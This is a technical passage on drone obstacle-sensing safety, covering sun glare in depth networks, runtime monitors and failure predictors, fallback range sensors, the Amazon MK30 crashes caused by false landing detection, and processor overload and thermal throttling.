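A quadrotor can turn its cameras away from the sun without changing course, but they may then no longer cover the direction of travel, which was the main cause of collisions in the tight spaces that Azad and colleagues studied. Changing the route keeps the cameras pointing forward but makes the flight longer. Flying 30° to one side of the direct line and then 30° to the other adds about 15% to the distance. An operator can sometimes avoid both problems by scheduling the flight for when the sun is higher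 or behind the drone, if the rear cameras are not needed.

More cameras help if at least one sees the obstacle without facing the sun. Two cameras that point the same way are likely to fail together. Each extra camera also adds weight and onboard processing load. Infrared distance sensors may not solve the problem, because sunlight can interfere with them too.

#### Training with artificial suns

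Skydio also trained its depth network to cope with glare. Nobody could label the true distance of every pixel in its flight images, so the company painted artificial suns onto real ones. According to Martiros, it simulated how imperfections in a lens spread the light. Training then penalised the difference between the network's depth estimates for the original image and the altered one:

L = |D(image with sun) − D(original image)|

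D stands for the estimated depth. This teaches the network to ignore the glare without needing measured distances, but if the original estimate is wrong, the network learns to repeat the error. Where the painted sun completely covers a branch in both cameras, the images no longer show where the branch is, so the penalty rewards a guess. Martiros mentions the safer alternative of training the network to report high uncertainty there.

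Later work on bad weather supports training on difficult images in general. *RobuSTereo* (2025) used an adverse-weather dataset to improve stereo depth estimates in rain, including on wet roads that reflect like mirrors. Those results may not apply to sun glare, though, and Skydio's 2020 presentation gives no figures for how much the artificial suns reduced errors or collisions.

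## Recognising inputs the network was not trained for

Training with artificial suns prepares a depth network for the kinds of glare its engineers anticipated. In service, a drone will also meet conditions missing from the training data. Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution. The network still outputs distances for such an image, as it does with glare, but they may be badly wrong.

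Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list faulty sensors, weather worse than the designers expected, and situations too dangerous or expensive to record among the causes of inputs a network was not trained for. They also point out that a network can fail on things its training data did contain, because of its structure or how engineers trained it. If a drone's training data contained hardly any wires, a detector of unfamiliar images might raise an alarm at one. If the data contained thousands of wires and the network still misses them, the detector treats a wire as familiar and raises no alarm.

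### Unfamiliar, wrong or unsafe

A runtime monitor can check whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the network's output is wrong, or whether the flight is about to become unsafe. These three checks can give different results, as examples for a drone with a depth network show.

| Situation | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong depth? | Unsafe flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oddly coloured sunset over an open field | Yes | No | No |
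| Ordinary bright sky that hides a wire ahead | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary scene, wrong distance to a building far from the route | No | Yes | No |
| Strong gust beside a wall | No | No | Yes |

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this difference on a real quadrotor, whose task was to land on a red box among clutter. The software described the objects in the camera image and converted the descriptions into numbers for a fast detector, at up to 18.8 images a second. A keyboard on the ground, new to the system, triggered the detector. A language model then correctly classified the landing as still possible. When another quadrotor was sitting on the box, the drone had to land elsewhere.

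*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compares detecting unfamiliar images with detecting a network's errors in image classification. The researchers built 27 test sets that mixed normal images with unfamiliar ones, which showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained changes designed to mislead a network. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector of them. In most tests with new kinds of object, even this detector missed more than 7% of the errors, because the networks also misclassified familiar images. It missed a larger share in the other tests.

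A monitor that rejects every unfamiliar image also rejects results the network got right. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), brightening images by a factor of 2 reduced one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. Rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct results for every error. The paper therefore defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong outputs and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

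For a depth network, an engineer must also decide how large an error must be to count as wrong, since every distance it estimates is slightly off. An error of 2 m may not matter when the obstacle is 60 m away, but it does matter when the drone needs 13.8 m to stop and the obstacle is 15 m away.

### Measuring how unusual an image is

The simplest detectors use statistics of the whole image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one that measures brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the number of edges. They recorded how each property varied in the training images and rejected any new image with an extreme value. This method takes little computing, but a small patch of glare could hide a branch without changing any of the four properties much.

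**Reconstruction error** comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on normal images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels:

E = (1/N)·Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

N is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of a pixel and x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt brightness. If every pixel is off by 4 levels, E is 16. If an unfamiliar branch covers 1% of the image and its pixels are off by 40 levels, E rises to only about 32, which may be within the normal range. Glare may even lower the error, because a uniform white patch is easy to rebuild.

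**Distance in feature space** uses numbers from inside the depth network itself. Between the image and the output, the network computes hundreds of features, which respond to patterns such as edges and textures. The monitor stores their average μ and their covariance C for normal images, then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new image's features f:

M = (f − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(f − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance, M, has the same form as the normalised innovation test. Suppose two independent features have averages of 10 and 4 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. An image with features of 14 and 7 is two standard deviations from the first average and three from the second, so M = 2² + 3² = 13. If the features followed a normal distribution, M would exceed 9.21 for 1% of images like those used in training. Real features rarely follow that distribution closely, so engineers usually set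 the limit using images they kept out of training.

A version that needs less computation stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training images and rejects any input with a value outside these ranges. Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out training images that the network misclassifies, because these outliers widen the ranges. Doing so raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

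**Disagreement among networks** requires several networks that engineers trained separately for the same task. The monitor calculates the variance of their K distance estimates:

s² = (1/K)·Σ(dₖ − d̄)²

Here dₖ is one network's estimate and d̄ is the average. Five networks might place a trunk at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 m, which gives a standard deviation s of 0.14 m. In glare, they might give 5, 6, 8, 12 and 19 m. The average is still 10 m, but s is 5.1 m. The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake, which is more likely if they were trained on the same images. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computation as running one. A related method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with different parts switched off at random.

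**Conformal prediction** uses a network's measured errors to set a margin of error for its later estimates. An engineer might run the network on 1,000 images it was not trained on, with known distances, and find that 95% of the errors are below 0.8 m. The software then treats each later estimate as uncertain by 0.8 m. This margin is valid only while later images resemble those 1,000.

Dario and colleagues argue that a monitor based on a network's features or outputs should be classed as a detector of model errors, not of unfamiliar inputs. An odd feature value may arise because the image is unusual or because the network has misprocessed an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

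#### Checking for the features a network needs

A monitor can check that the features needed for a good result are present, instead of looking for anything unusual. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) did this for a network that locates the corners of a runway. They point out that an image can look valid and produce a confident output even though the network has not picked up the features it normally relies on. The European aviation regulator EASA has proposed guidance that covers monitoring a network's internal representation as well as its inputs and outputs.

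The researchers broke the network's features into 512 simpler patterns. Some, such as runway edges and markings, appeared at similar rates in images from four sources, while others were specific to the look of one source. A monitor that used only 34 of the patterns separated images with a runway from images without one, with an AUROC of 0.96. This is easier than detecting when the network has put a visible corner in the wrong place.

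The idea is also harder to apply to obstacle avoidance. A runway should be in view during a landing, so missing runway features are suspicious. A drone often has no obstacle ahead, so missing obstacle features may mean either clear air or a hidden branch.

### Predicting failure from past errors

A monitor can also learn directly from the depth system's mistakes. At Carnegie Mellon University, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built one for a drone that estimated depth with a single forward camera. During data collection, the drone also carried a stereo pair. The researchers used both depth estimates to judge which of a set of 5 m flight paths would hit something, and treated the stereo result as correct. The score that the monitor had to learn was

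y = paths judged correctly / all paths

If 60 of 78 paths matched the stereo result, y would be 0.77. The training set had 50,000 images from summer and winter forests, and the validation set had another 10,000. The monitor used the current image and the apparent motion between recent images to predict how likely the depth system was to fail, on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not need the depth estimate itself. When the prediction exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways or vertically for a few seconds to get a better view.

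In tethered flights through a forest at 1.5 m/s, the drone flew more than 1,000 m (about 11 minutes) on average before a pilot had to step in. It did significantly better with the monitor. The monitor flagged overexposed images, rapid turns and open ground, an unfamiliar environment.

The researchers also compared the learned monitor with each depth system's own estimate of its uncertainty. For both approaches, they discarded the images rated least reliable and measured the depth error in the rest. The errors were smaller with the monitor, and its advantage was greatest with the least accurate of the three depth systems, whose own uncertainty estimates were hardly better than chance.

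A year later, in *Learning robust failure response for autonomous vision based flight*, Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017) added a way to learn which recovery manoeuvre suits each kind of failure. They demonstrated it on an autonomous quadrotor.

#### A limit on the predictor's error rate

Neither Carnegie Mellon system came with a guaranteed error rate. Researchers at Princeton University addressed this in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022). Their drone chose among recorded manoeuvres using a depth image. A separate network used the four latest depth images to predict, 20 times a second, whether the drone would crash. The drone needed about 0.5 s to stop, so a useful warning had to come at least ten images before the collision.

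The researchers counted errors per flight. A flight that would have been safe counts as a false alarm if the predictor raises even one alarm, and a crash counts as missed if no alarm comes before it. With probability 1 − δ, the expected error rate on new flights is at most

training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

N is the number of training environments, and KL measures how much the final training changed the predictor from its starting point. The margin grows with that change because a predictor that adapts heavily to its training data may do worse in other environments. With 10,000 environments and δ at 1%, the margin is 2.2 percentage points when KL is zero.

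| Setting | Crashes without the predictor (simulation) | Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong in real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly placed obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Extra obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |

Whenever the predictor stopped a real flight, the researchers repeated the flight without it to see whether the drone would have crashed. The predictor warned of all 11 crashes and raised three false alarms. Eleven crashes are too few to establish a low miss rate, since a predictor that misses 24% of crashes would still catch all 11 about one time in twenty.

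Overall accuracy is a poor goal for such a predictor. In a simplified example in which 12.5% of flights failed, the most accurate predictor never raised an alarm. It was right 87.5% of the time and missed every failure. To avoid this, Farid and colleagues also trained predictors to minimise

(1 − λ)·(share of crashes missed) + λ·(share of safe flights interrupted)

A small λ gives more weight to missed crashes and accepts more false alarms in return.

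In the real flights, a motion-capture system located the drone and the obstacles, and software generated clean depth images from those positions, so the flights did not test the predictor on camera faults. The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, so it does not cover a drone that moves from a sparse wood to a dense one.

### Detecting a decline in performance

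*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same laboratory, deals with that change of surroundings. The researchers ignored how the environment looked and checked whether the drone was flying worse than its training had guaranteed. They gave each flight a cost:

cost = max(0, 1 − d/d₀)

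Here d is the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight and d₀ is a chosen safety distance. With d₀ at 50 cm, a flight that passes an obstacle at 25 cm costs 0.5, and one that stays at least 50 cm away costs nothing. Training on simulated environments produced a navigation policy and an upper limit on its average cost in similar surroundings. If the average cost of n new flights exceeds that limit by τ, the probability of such a bad result in surroundings no harder than those in training is at most

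p = exp(−2nτ²)

With ten flights, the excess τ must reach 0.39 before p falls below 5%. If the guaranteed limit were 0.2, the drone would have to average 0.59, which corresponds to passing obstacles at about 20 cm. With 100 flights, an excess of 0.12 would be enough. The method can also show that the surroundings are no harder than in training, or be inconclusive.

In one simulation, researchers rearranged the obstacles without making the task harder. Two standard detectors based on the network's output scores flagged 98.6% and 100% of the test sets as unfamiliar, while the performance-based methods flagged 0.1%.

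The same researchers flew a real drone ten times in each of several conditions. A fan produced wind of up to about 5 m/s, which the depth images could not show, and the method raised an alarm at the highest fan setting. It did not react to easier obstacle courses. It also raised no alarm on a harder course with narrower gaps, where p was at most 0.19 and an alarm required 0.05.

The method is too slow for an emergency alarm because it needs ten flights, and the drone has to fly badly before it can react. It suits an operator deciding whether a fleet may keep working at a new site. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future, so the drone would not have to come close to obstacles first.

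### Comparing monitors on one footing

A detector of unfamiliar images and a predictor of crashes usually come with different scores, which makes them hard to compare. Dario and colleagues measured three kinds of monitor by their effect on the same network, which finds runways in images taken during landing. For each monitor, they calculated three shares of all images:

- the safety gain, meaning images with a wrong result that the monitor rejects;
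- the residual hazard, meaning images with a wrong result that it accepts;
- the availability cost, meaning images with a correct result that it rejects.

One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach. Another was the detector based on four image properties. The last compared the network's features with a set of boxes around normal values. Without any monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images.

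| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | All images rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Network features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 48% |

The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, compare the monitors with chance. A monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the errors. The checks on operating conditions and image properties did barely better than chance, while the feature monitor did almost twice as well. Together, the three caught nearly half the errors but rejected 31% of all images unnecessarily. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

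The ranking changed when the researchers degraded the images. With strong out-of-focus blur, the network was wrong on 61.6% of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, so it caught all the errors but also discarded every correct result. The feature monitor caught only about a fifth of the errors. With medium frosted blur, however, the image-property monitor missed most errors. The network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught the error in only 6% of all images.

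These monitors were deliberately simple, and the task was landing an aircraft on a runway. The method of comparison also applies to drones, but the effect of a rejection depends on what the software does next. Rejecting a third of the depth images may be tolerable if the planner only ignores each rejected image, but not if every rejection stops the flight.

### Setting the alarm threshold

In the earlier example of a monitor that checks 30 frames a second, requiring ten flagged frames in a row reduced the 18 false alarms a minute but delayed real alarms by 0.33 s. The rule reduces false alarms less when successive frames are similar, because a cloud or an unusual wall that triggers the monitor in one frame is usually still in view in the next.

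The table assumes that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of good frames in every case, and varies only the chance that another flag follows.

| Chance that the next good frame is also flagged | False alarms when ten in a row are required |
|---|---|
| 1% (frames are independent) | practically never |
| 50% | about one an hour |
| 90% | one every 86 seconds |

Even with the ten-frame rule, the drone could raise a false alarm every minute and a half. A designer who assumes that frames are independent would expect the rule to eliminate these false alarms.

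The rule also delays real alarms by more than 0.33 s if the monitor misses some bad frames. If it flags each bad frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it takes about 19 frames on average, or 0.62 s, to flag ten in a row. At 12 m/s, the drone flies 7.5 m in that time. Requiring flags on eight of the last ten frames would be quicker, since the monitor would flag at least eight in 93% of ten-frame periods, but it would also allow more false alarms.

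Individual flags are even less reliable when faults are rare. Suppose glare spoils one frame in 1,000, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad frames and 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 frames, it flags 90 bad ones and 999 good ones, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. One remedy is for the drone to slow down after a few flagged frames, which does little harm if the flags are false, and to respond more strongly only after more evidence.

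An assessor should ask for the false alarm rate per flight hour on complete recorded flights, not per frame. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per ten hours, an operator needs about 30 hours of normal flight with no false alarms. Those flights should include low sun, shadows and changing weather, and the engineer should set the alarm threshold before analysing them.

### What these monitors can still miss

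If a network was trained on sunny images, a detector of unfamiliar inputs may accept an image in which a white patch of glare hides a branch, because glare was common in the training data. A monitor trained on the network's errors can do better, because it can learn that overexposed images often give wrong depths even if they are common. However, the monitor needs accurate training labels. In the Carnegie Mellon forest data, the labels came from another pair of cameras, which the same sun could have blinded. Lidar or views from other directions would provide safer references. Software can also treat the area around the sun's calculated position as unknown, however normal the image looks.

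False satellite signals do not alter camera images, so a monitor that uses only images cannot detect them directly. A monitor that uses the estimated position has a better chance, but Panda showed in simulation that false positions can look normal to learned detectors and still ruin most missions. The main defence is still to check the position against a sensor that does not use GNSS. A performance-based monitor might detect spoofing through its effects, as it detected wind, if it measures clearance with a depth sensor. If it calculates clearance from a stored map and the false position, a dangerously close pass can look safe.

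A learned monitor can also fail on the same input as the network it monitors. In the runway tests, heavy random noise made the network wrong on 81.6% of images, and the feature monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. The simpler check of image properties rejected every image. Running simple checks first, as Dario and colleagues recommend, removes the obvious cases before they reach the learned monitor. Engineers can also verify a fixed rule, such as a maximum speed in low light, more easily than a trained network.

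The structure of a learned monitor can also limit the damage. The monitor by Valentin and colleagues rejects an image by default, and each useful pattern it finds can only increase its confidence in the image. A reviewer can inspect the few dozen patterns it uses, which makes mistakes easier to trace, but a misleading image could still contain the right patterns and be accepted.

A statistical guarantee holds only under its assumptions. If the training flights included no low sun, the Princeton limit on wrong predictions does not apply to a flight into the sunset. A radar reading that contradicts the depth map is still useful on such a flight, even if neither the depth network nor its monitor was trained on similar scenes.

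## Choosing a fallback sensor and keeping the computer from overload

Once a monitor has rejected the cameras' depth estimates, the drone needs another way to measure its distance from obstacles. The replacement has to work in the conditions that made the cameras unreliable, and the onboard computer has to process its data in time.

### Comparing the candidates

Lidar, infrared time-of-flight sensors, radar and ultrasound all send out a signal and detect its reflection, so they also work in the dark. Most of them calculate distance from the signal's travel time:

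r = c·t/2

Here r is the distance, c is the speed of light or sound, and t is the round-trip time. Light returns from a wall 10 m away in 67 billionths of a second. Sound takes 58 thousandths of a second, during which a drone moving at 12 m/s flies 70 cm.

Event cameras and thermal cameras emit no signals. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen, rather than whole frames. A thermal camera forms an image from the heat objects radiate. Like an ordinary camera, neither measures distance directly.

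The ranges and weights in the table are rough figures for units that small drones can carry.

| Sensor | Range | Weight | What saturates or confuses it | Causes of failure shared with ordinary cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning lidar | 20–100 m | 0.2–1 kg | Rain, fog, dust, glass, still water | Fog, dust, dirt on the window, to some extent the sun |
| Infrared time-of-flight | 1–10 m | 1–50 g | Sunlight, dark surfaces, other infrared sources | Sun, fog, dust, dirt |
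| Radar | 5–100 m, depending on the object | 20–300 g | Small non-metallic objects, repeated reflections, other radars | Few |
| Ultrasound | 0.2–5 m | 5–20 g | Propeller noise, wind, soft or slanted surfaces | Few |
| Event camera | Similar to an ordinary camera | 20–100 g | Low contrast, flickering light | Darkness, fog, dirty lens, to some extent the sun |
| Thermal camera | Tens of metres for warm objects | 10–200 g | Objects as warm as their background, glass, rain | Thick fog, dirty lens, sun in the picture |

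For a drone that often flies towards a low sun, the last column matters more than the range. An infrared time-of-flight sensor is light and cheap, but the sun can disable it at the same time as the cameras. Radar is the better choice for glare, smoke and dust. Lidar gives a more detailed picture and works well at night, but Shen and colleagues' 420 g drone could hardly lift one. Ultrasound is mainly useful for measuring height during the last few metres of a landing.

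Thin cables are hard for every sensor in the table to detect. Radar can pick up a metal power line, especially at a right angle, but a fibre-optic cable may contain little metal to reflect the signal. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that one of Amazon's delivery drones struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage while taking off near Detroit on 20 November 2026, then became entangled in power lines. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, is still investigating.

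When any of the four sensors that rely on reflections detects none, the air ahead may be clear or the sensor may be blind. A wet black surface or a tilted pane of glass can give the same empty reading as open sky. The planner should therefore treat an empty reading as free space only when the sensor's own measures of signal quality and background light are normal.

### Sunlight in an infrared range sensor

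An infrared time-of-flight sensor has to detect its own weak light against the infrared part of sunlight. A filter in front of the detector blocks most other wavelengths. Many sensors work near 940 nanometres, where water vapour in the air absorbs some of the sunlight, but much of it still gets through.

Suppose the sensor spreads 1 watt of infrared light over 1 square metre of a wall 1 m away. Full sun can add about 15 watts per square metre at the wavelengths the filter passes, so sunlight is 15 times stronger. At 4 m, the sensor's light covers 16 times the area, so sunlight is 240 times stronger.

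A steady background would do little harm if the sensor could subtract it exactly. But light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so the count varies even when the brightness does not. If the detector receives S photons of its own light and B photons of sunlight, the random variation is about √(S + B), and the signal-to-noise ratio is

S/√(S + B)

S falls with the square of the distance, while B stays the same. When sunlight dominates, the maximum usable range is therefore inversely proportional to the fourth root of the sunlight, B. A hundred times more sunlight, roughly the difference between a dark overcast day and full sun, shortens the range by a factor of 3.2, so a sensor that reaches 8 m under the clouds would reach only 2.5 m in full sun.

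Saturation is a more abrupt failure. In many of these sensors, each pixel collects the returning light in two or more storage areas that open at slightly different times. The sensor calculates distance from the differences between the stored charges. If sunlight fills all the storage areas, those differences disappear. A shorter exposure prevents this but also collects less of the sensor's own light.

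Other sensors, including many lidars, use detectors that respond to a single photon and then need a moment to recover. A sunlight photon can trigger such a detector before the reflection arrives. If sunlight triggers it at an average rate λ, the chance of this happening is

P = 1 − exp(−2λr/c)

At 10 million sunlight photons a second, the chance that sunlight triggers the sensor before its own light pulse returns is 12% for an object 2 m away, 49% at 10 m and 74% at 20 m. Each early trigger gives a distance that is too short, so the sensor sends out many pulses and looks for the distance at which detections cluster. In stronger light, the cluster disappears into the background.

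Lidar works better in sunlight because it concentrates its light in a narrow beam and its detector receives light only from the small spot the beam hits. It can still saturate when it points at the sun or at a nearby reflective road sign. An assessor should ask for the range measured on a dark surface in full sun, since a manufacturer's headline figure may come from a white target indoors.

### Radar in darkness and smoke

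*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* tested radar as an alternative to cameras. The researchers threw or swung balls of three sizes at a stationary 2 kg quadrotor 390 times, in light, darkness and smoke. A camera could not pick out the ball in darkness or smoke. Beyond 1 m, the radar's average detection rate was 87% in light, 91% in darkness and 80% in smoke. With the smallest ball in smoke, the software decided to dodge in only 70% of throws.

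In flight, the quadrotor dodged the ball in all 20 tethered indoor tests and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. No false alarm set off a manoeuvre. None of the flights took place in smoke, because the indoor positioning system failed there.

The radar chip can in theory detect objects up to 250 m away, but the chosen settings limited it to about 14.6 m. Small objects shortened the range considerably. In outdoor flights at a nominal 3.5 m/s, the software reacted to balls 3.5 to 10 m away. Average position errors reached 0.93 m in one direction, more than the 0.8 m combined radius of the drone and the ball, so the controller added another metre of clearance.

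These results support radar as a defence against moving objects, but not yet as a replacement for the cameras when flying among trees. To avoid false alarms, the software discards any point that moves over the ground at less than 0.5 m/s and dodges only objects that move at 1 m/s or more, so it would ignore the trunk in the earlier example. Using radar to avoid trees and walls would require different software that can tell real obstacles from the many stray reflections off the ground.

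Errors in satellite positioning could also affect the filter for stationary objects. To determine whether an object is moving over the ground, the software subtracts the drone's own velocity, which comes from PX4's state estimator. If false satellite signals made that velocity wrong by 1 m/s, a tree straight ahead could appear to move at 1 m/s and trigger a dodge, even though the measured distance to the tree would still be correct.

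### Two Amazon drones that switched off their motors in flight

On 16 December 2024, wrong altitude readings destroyed two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones. The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises like an aeroplane. It is too heavy to count as a small drone under US rules, but small drones also have to determine when they have landed.

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal, gives the most detailed account of the crashes. Shortly before 10 a.m., in a test at Amazon's range in Pendleton, Oregon, the first drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back and began to land on an asphalt pad. At 217 feet (66 m), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone cut power and fell from 183 feet (56 m) above the taxiway.

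#### The dispute over rain and contact switches

Bloomberg's reporters read documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents. According to their article, faulty lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed, so it stopped the propellers. The drones were flying through light rain, and a recent software update had made the lidar more prone to wrong readings in rain.

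Bloomberg also reported that the MK30 lacks a backup that Amazon had included in its previous model, the MK27. The backup was a pair of squat switches, metal prongs under the aircraft that the ground pushes in on landing. One person familiar with the design said that the MK27's software confirmed a landing when two of three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Three people told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes.

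Amazon called the reporting "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used several sensor inputs to keep a single wrong lidar reading from causing an accident, but she declined to explain how the new system works. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* repeats Amazon's reply and the rain explanation, but it takes the explanation from Bloomberg, so it is not independent confirmation.

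The NTSB's final report contradicts the part about the weather. There was no rain in the area that day, according to the report as cited in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The probable cause statement, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, attributes the loss of engine power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and does not mention rain or switches.

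In all these accounts, a wrong altitude followed a software update, but it is doubtful that rain triggered the error that day. Dust is a separate and less disputed problem, since Amazon itself said that dust at its Phoenix-area site could, in extremely rare cases, cause inaccurate altitude data. Amazon paused commercial flights in January 2025, and the FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March.

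The argument about the switches is plausible but unproven. At 66 m, nothing would have pushed in either prong, so the switches would have outvoted the lidar by two to one if Amazon had kept the MK27's rule in the new software. Amazon may have dropped the switches because the MK30 releases packages from about 4 m up and no longer needs to land in customers' gardens.

#### How much authority one sensor should have

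No single sensor should be able to switch off the motors in flight. The two crashes within four minutes also show that a second lidar of the same kind would have been a poor safeguard, because the same update could have affected both lidars.

A vote among different sensors is safer, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly indicates a landing once in 1,000 flights. If the errors are independent, two sensors will be wrong together in about 3 flights per million. If each sensor shares 5% of its errors with one of the other two, the figure rises to nearly 80 per million. On the MK27, if mud had jammed both prongs, they could have outvoted a correct lidar.

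The voting rule should also depend on which mistake is worse. Running the motors for a few seconds after landing does little harm, but shutting them down at 66 m destroys the aircraft. Software should therefore stop the motors only when all the available evidence indicates that the drone has landed. The barometer can confirm that the drone is near the height of the landing pad, and the flight controller can check whether the aircraft stays still when it reduces thrust. The opposite rule makes sense for braking in front of an obstacle. A warning from any one sensor should be enough to slow the drone, because an unnecessary slowdown uses up only time and some battery charge.

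Software could also detect the mistake afterwards, because an accelerometer reads about 1 g on the ground and in a steady hover but almost zero in free fall. A fall from 66 m takes about 3.7 seconds, which may leave time to restart the motors on some aircraft.

### How a fallback can overload the computer

Switching to a fallback gives the computer more work at a bad moment. It has to process data from the new sensor, while the monitor keeps checking the cameras and the planner looks for a new route. The load on a processor is

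U = Σ cᵢ·fᵢ

where cᵢ is the time that task i takes per run and fᵢ is the number of runs per second. Above 100%, the processor cannot keep up. The table shows an invented but realistic example.

| Task | Time per run | Runs per second | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth network | 40 ms | 15 | 60% |
| Monitor of the depth network | 8 ms | 15 | 12% |
| Lidar processing, after the switch | 15 ms | 10 | 15% |
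| Extra planning, after the switch | 5 ms | 12 | 6% |

The load is 72% before the switch and 93% after it. If heat then makes every task take 25% longer, it rises to 116%.

Even below 100%, the tasks can delay one another. On most onboard computers, the processors and sensors share memory. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large neural networks on robots, describes how networks and sensor data compete for access to this memory, which can leave a processor idle while it waits for data. Software that combines several sensors may also have to wait for the slowest one. The survey cites sudden delays of 10 to 40 ms from queues and irregular scheduling. These figures may be too high for most small drones, which run smaller networks. Still, on any computer with shared memory, a component can meet its deadline when tested alone and miss it when everything runs together.

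#### When frames wait in a queue

If the software processes every frame in order and cannot keep up, its output describes an increasingly old scene. The radar quadrotor provides real figures for this. Its sensor delivers a frame every 10 ms, but its Raspberry Pi 4B, a small low-cost computer, needs an average of 13.65 ms to process one. With an ordinary queue, the age of the frame being processed after t seconds would be about

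(1 − 10/13.65)·t

After 2 seconds, the software would be working on a scene from half a second earlier, and after 10 seconds, on one from 2.7 seconds earlier. Every result would still look normal. The researchers avoided this lag by giving the tracker a queue with room for only one frame, so it always takes the newest frame and skips the others.

#### When heat slows the chip

A computer chip protects itself from overheating by running more slowly. In a simple model, its temperature settles at

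T = T_air + R·P

where P is the power it uses and R is the temperature rise per watt. Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, assume 2 °C per watt and 25 watts for a large object-detection network that runs continuously. In air at 45 °C, the chip would settle at 95 °C, but it reaches its limit of 90 °C after about a minute and slows down. The small networks then slow down along with the large one.

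The simulated two-minute missions used processing times measured on real camera recordings. With the large network always running, the chip ran slowed for 20% of the mission at 45 °C and 76% at 55 °C. Software that switched to smaller networks when results came late reduced this to 12% and 36%, but the chip was already hot by the time the software detected the delay.

The proposed method predicts the chip's temperature five seconds ahead and avoids any network that would bring it to 88 °C. At 45 °C outside, a chip at 86 °C may still run the large network, because the predicted temperature is 87.4 °C. If the chip is at 87 °C, the prediction is 88.2 °C, so the software chooses a smaller network. With this rule, the chip never slowed down in the main tests. At 55 °C outside, 25% of results were late, compared with 32% for the software that reacted to delays.

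A fixed temperature limit did almost as well on the chip the researchers had chosen it for. On a chip that heated up 20% more, the limit allowed slowdowns for up to 29% of the mission. The prediction still prevented them, because the researchers had given it the new chip's heating data.

The deadline in these tests was so tight that the large network missed it about half the time even on a cool chip. When the researchers allowed 25% more time, slowdowns did little harm and the method lost its advantage, so spare time in the schedule is itself a defence. The simulation also assumes a sealed box in the sun, and air from the propellers may cool a drone's computer better. An operator can check whether heat slows the computer by making a full-length flight on a hot day, since a short bench test with a cold chip will miss the problem.

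### Safe speed when latency rises

Suppose overload raises the latency of the drone in the earlier stopping example from 0.15 s to 0.6 s. At 12 m/s, it now flies 7.2 m instead of 1.8 m before it begins to brake, so its stopping distance grows from 13.8 m to 19.2 m. If its sensors detect the trunk at 15 m, the drone will hit it at about 7 m/s.

Solving the stopping rule for speed gives the fastest safe speed:

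v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·s)

Here s is the sensing range, t the latency and a the braking deceleration, still 6 m/s².

| Latency | Distance to stop from 12 m/s | Safe speed with 15 m of range | Safe speed with 5 m of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 13.8 m | 12.5 m/s | 6.9 m/s |
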